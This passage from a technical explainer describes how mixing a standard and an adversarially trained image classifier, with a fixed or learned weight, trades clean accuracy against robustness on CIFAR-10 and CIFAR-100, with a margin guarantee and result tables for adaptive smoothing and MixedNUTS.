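The logarithm turns the probabilities back into the scores that attacks such as AutoAttack expect, which avoids overstating the model's robustness. It does not change the predicted class.

The mixture comes with a guarantee. Suppose α is at least ½ and, everywhere within the budget, the robust network's probability for its chosen class is higher than for any other class by at least

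$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

If the robust network's margin is at least $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ everywhere within the budget, the mixture chooses the same class throughout. At worst, the standard network gives probability 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the right one, which contributes $-(1-\alpha)$ to the difference between the mixture's probabilities for the right and wrong classes. The robust network contributes at least $\alpha\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = 1-\alpha$, which cancels it. The guarantee therefore holds however fragile the standard network is. The required margin is 0.25 at α = 0.8, and at α = 0.5 the robust network has to be completely certain.

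For most adversarially trained networks, researchers can't verify the margin over the whole perturbation budget and can only estimate it by attacking the network. In practice, then, the guarantee usually just explains why mixing works.

### Why mixing can help on both kinds of image

Mixing relies on the robust network being confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues measured confidence on CIFAR-10 as the average gap between the two highest probabilities. The robust network's gap was 0.768 when it was right under PGD and 0.434 when it was wrong on clean images. The standard network's gap was 0.982 when it was right on clean images and 0.998 when it was wrong under attack.

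Take α = 0.6 and suppose that only "cat" and "truck" are in the running for a picture of a cat. If the image is clean, and the standard network is right but the robust one is wrong, "cat" leads by

$$0.4\times0.982 - 0.6\times0.434 = 0.13$$

If the image is under attack, and the standard network is wrong but the robust one is right, "cat" leads by

$$0.6\times0.768 - 0.4\times0.998 = 0.06$$

The mixture is right both times. With these averages, any α between about 0.57 and 0.69 works.

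Trusting whichever network is more confident would fail, because the standard network is most confident when an attack has fooled it. This is a danger for any method that weights branches by confidence, including *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense*, a 2026 two-branch defence for pre-trained encoders.

Bai and colleagues mixed an ordinary WideResNet-34-10 with one trained using TRADES, keeping α fixed. The mixture reached about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% under 20-step PGD. Training TRADES with a lower weight on robustness gave a clearly worse trade-off. It also required a new training run for each setting, whereas a user can change α at any time.

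### Letting a network choose the blend

In the full method, adaptive smoothing, a third network sets α separately for each image. Its design comes from Metzen and colleagues' detector, but it takes features from both classifiers as input. The classifiers' weights stay frozen.

The domain label is an imperfect target for this mixing network. When Bai and colleagues aimed an attack almost entirely at the robust network, the standard network classified the resulting images more accurately, because the perturbations transferred poorly. Which network is better therefore depends on which one the attacker targeted, as well as on whether the image is adversarial. The mixing network doesn't learn this from training only on the mixture's final answers either, because the robust network rarely fails during training. It classified 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 46% of attacked test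 images. Bai and colleagues combine the two losses, with a target that depends on how the image was attacked.

The table shows how the results depend on the attack used to train the mixing network. "Hidden" means the attacker could not use the mixing network's gradients. The adaptive version of AutoAttack can use them, and is also designed to lower α directly.

| Attack used to train the mixing network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, adaptive AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD (hidden) | CIFAR-100, adaptive AutoAttack |
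|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, mixing network hidden | 92.05% | 39.85% | 83.99% | 40.04% | 23.78% |
| PGD with full access | 92.07% | 39.70% | 83.96% | 39.80% | 26.17% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 91.51% | 42.66% | 80.90% | 39.26% | 32.80% |
| None (robust network alone, standard AutoAttack) | 84.92% | 53.09% | 69.17% | 40.86% | 36.98% |

On CIFAR-100, a mixing network trained on the weakest attack seems to reduce robustness very little until the attacker targets it, and then robustness drops by 13 points. Training on stronger attacks reduces the loss to 4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. Accuracy never falls to the level of the standard network, as it would with a router that the attacker always fools. A designer can rule out this drop by setting a minimum for α. With a minimum of 0.6, even an attacker with full control of the mixing network has to bring the robust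 network's margin below 0.67.

On CIFAR-10, the most robust mixture in the table compares poorly with Generalist, which needs only one network at test time. The mixture's clean accuracy is half a point higher, but it is 10 points less robust.

Stronger base networks give better results. *MixedNUTS* (2024) drops the mixing network and returns to a fixed α. Before mixing the classifiers' scores, it passes them through a nonlinear transformation that widens the useful difference in confidence. A grid search sets the transformation's three parameters, so nothing needs training.

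| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| *MixedNUTS* | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |

The robust network behind the first row has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so mixing adds 2 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' single vision transformer has since passed both mixtures on both measures. The case for mixing is stronger on CIFAR-100, where adaptive smoothing adds about ten points of clean accuracy to its robust network and loses about four points under AutoAttack. Robust networks still have much lower clean accuracy than standard ones on that dataset, so the standard network has more mistakes to correct.
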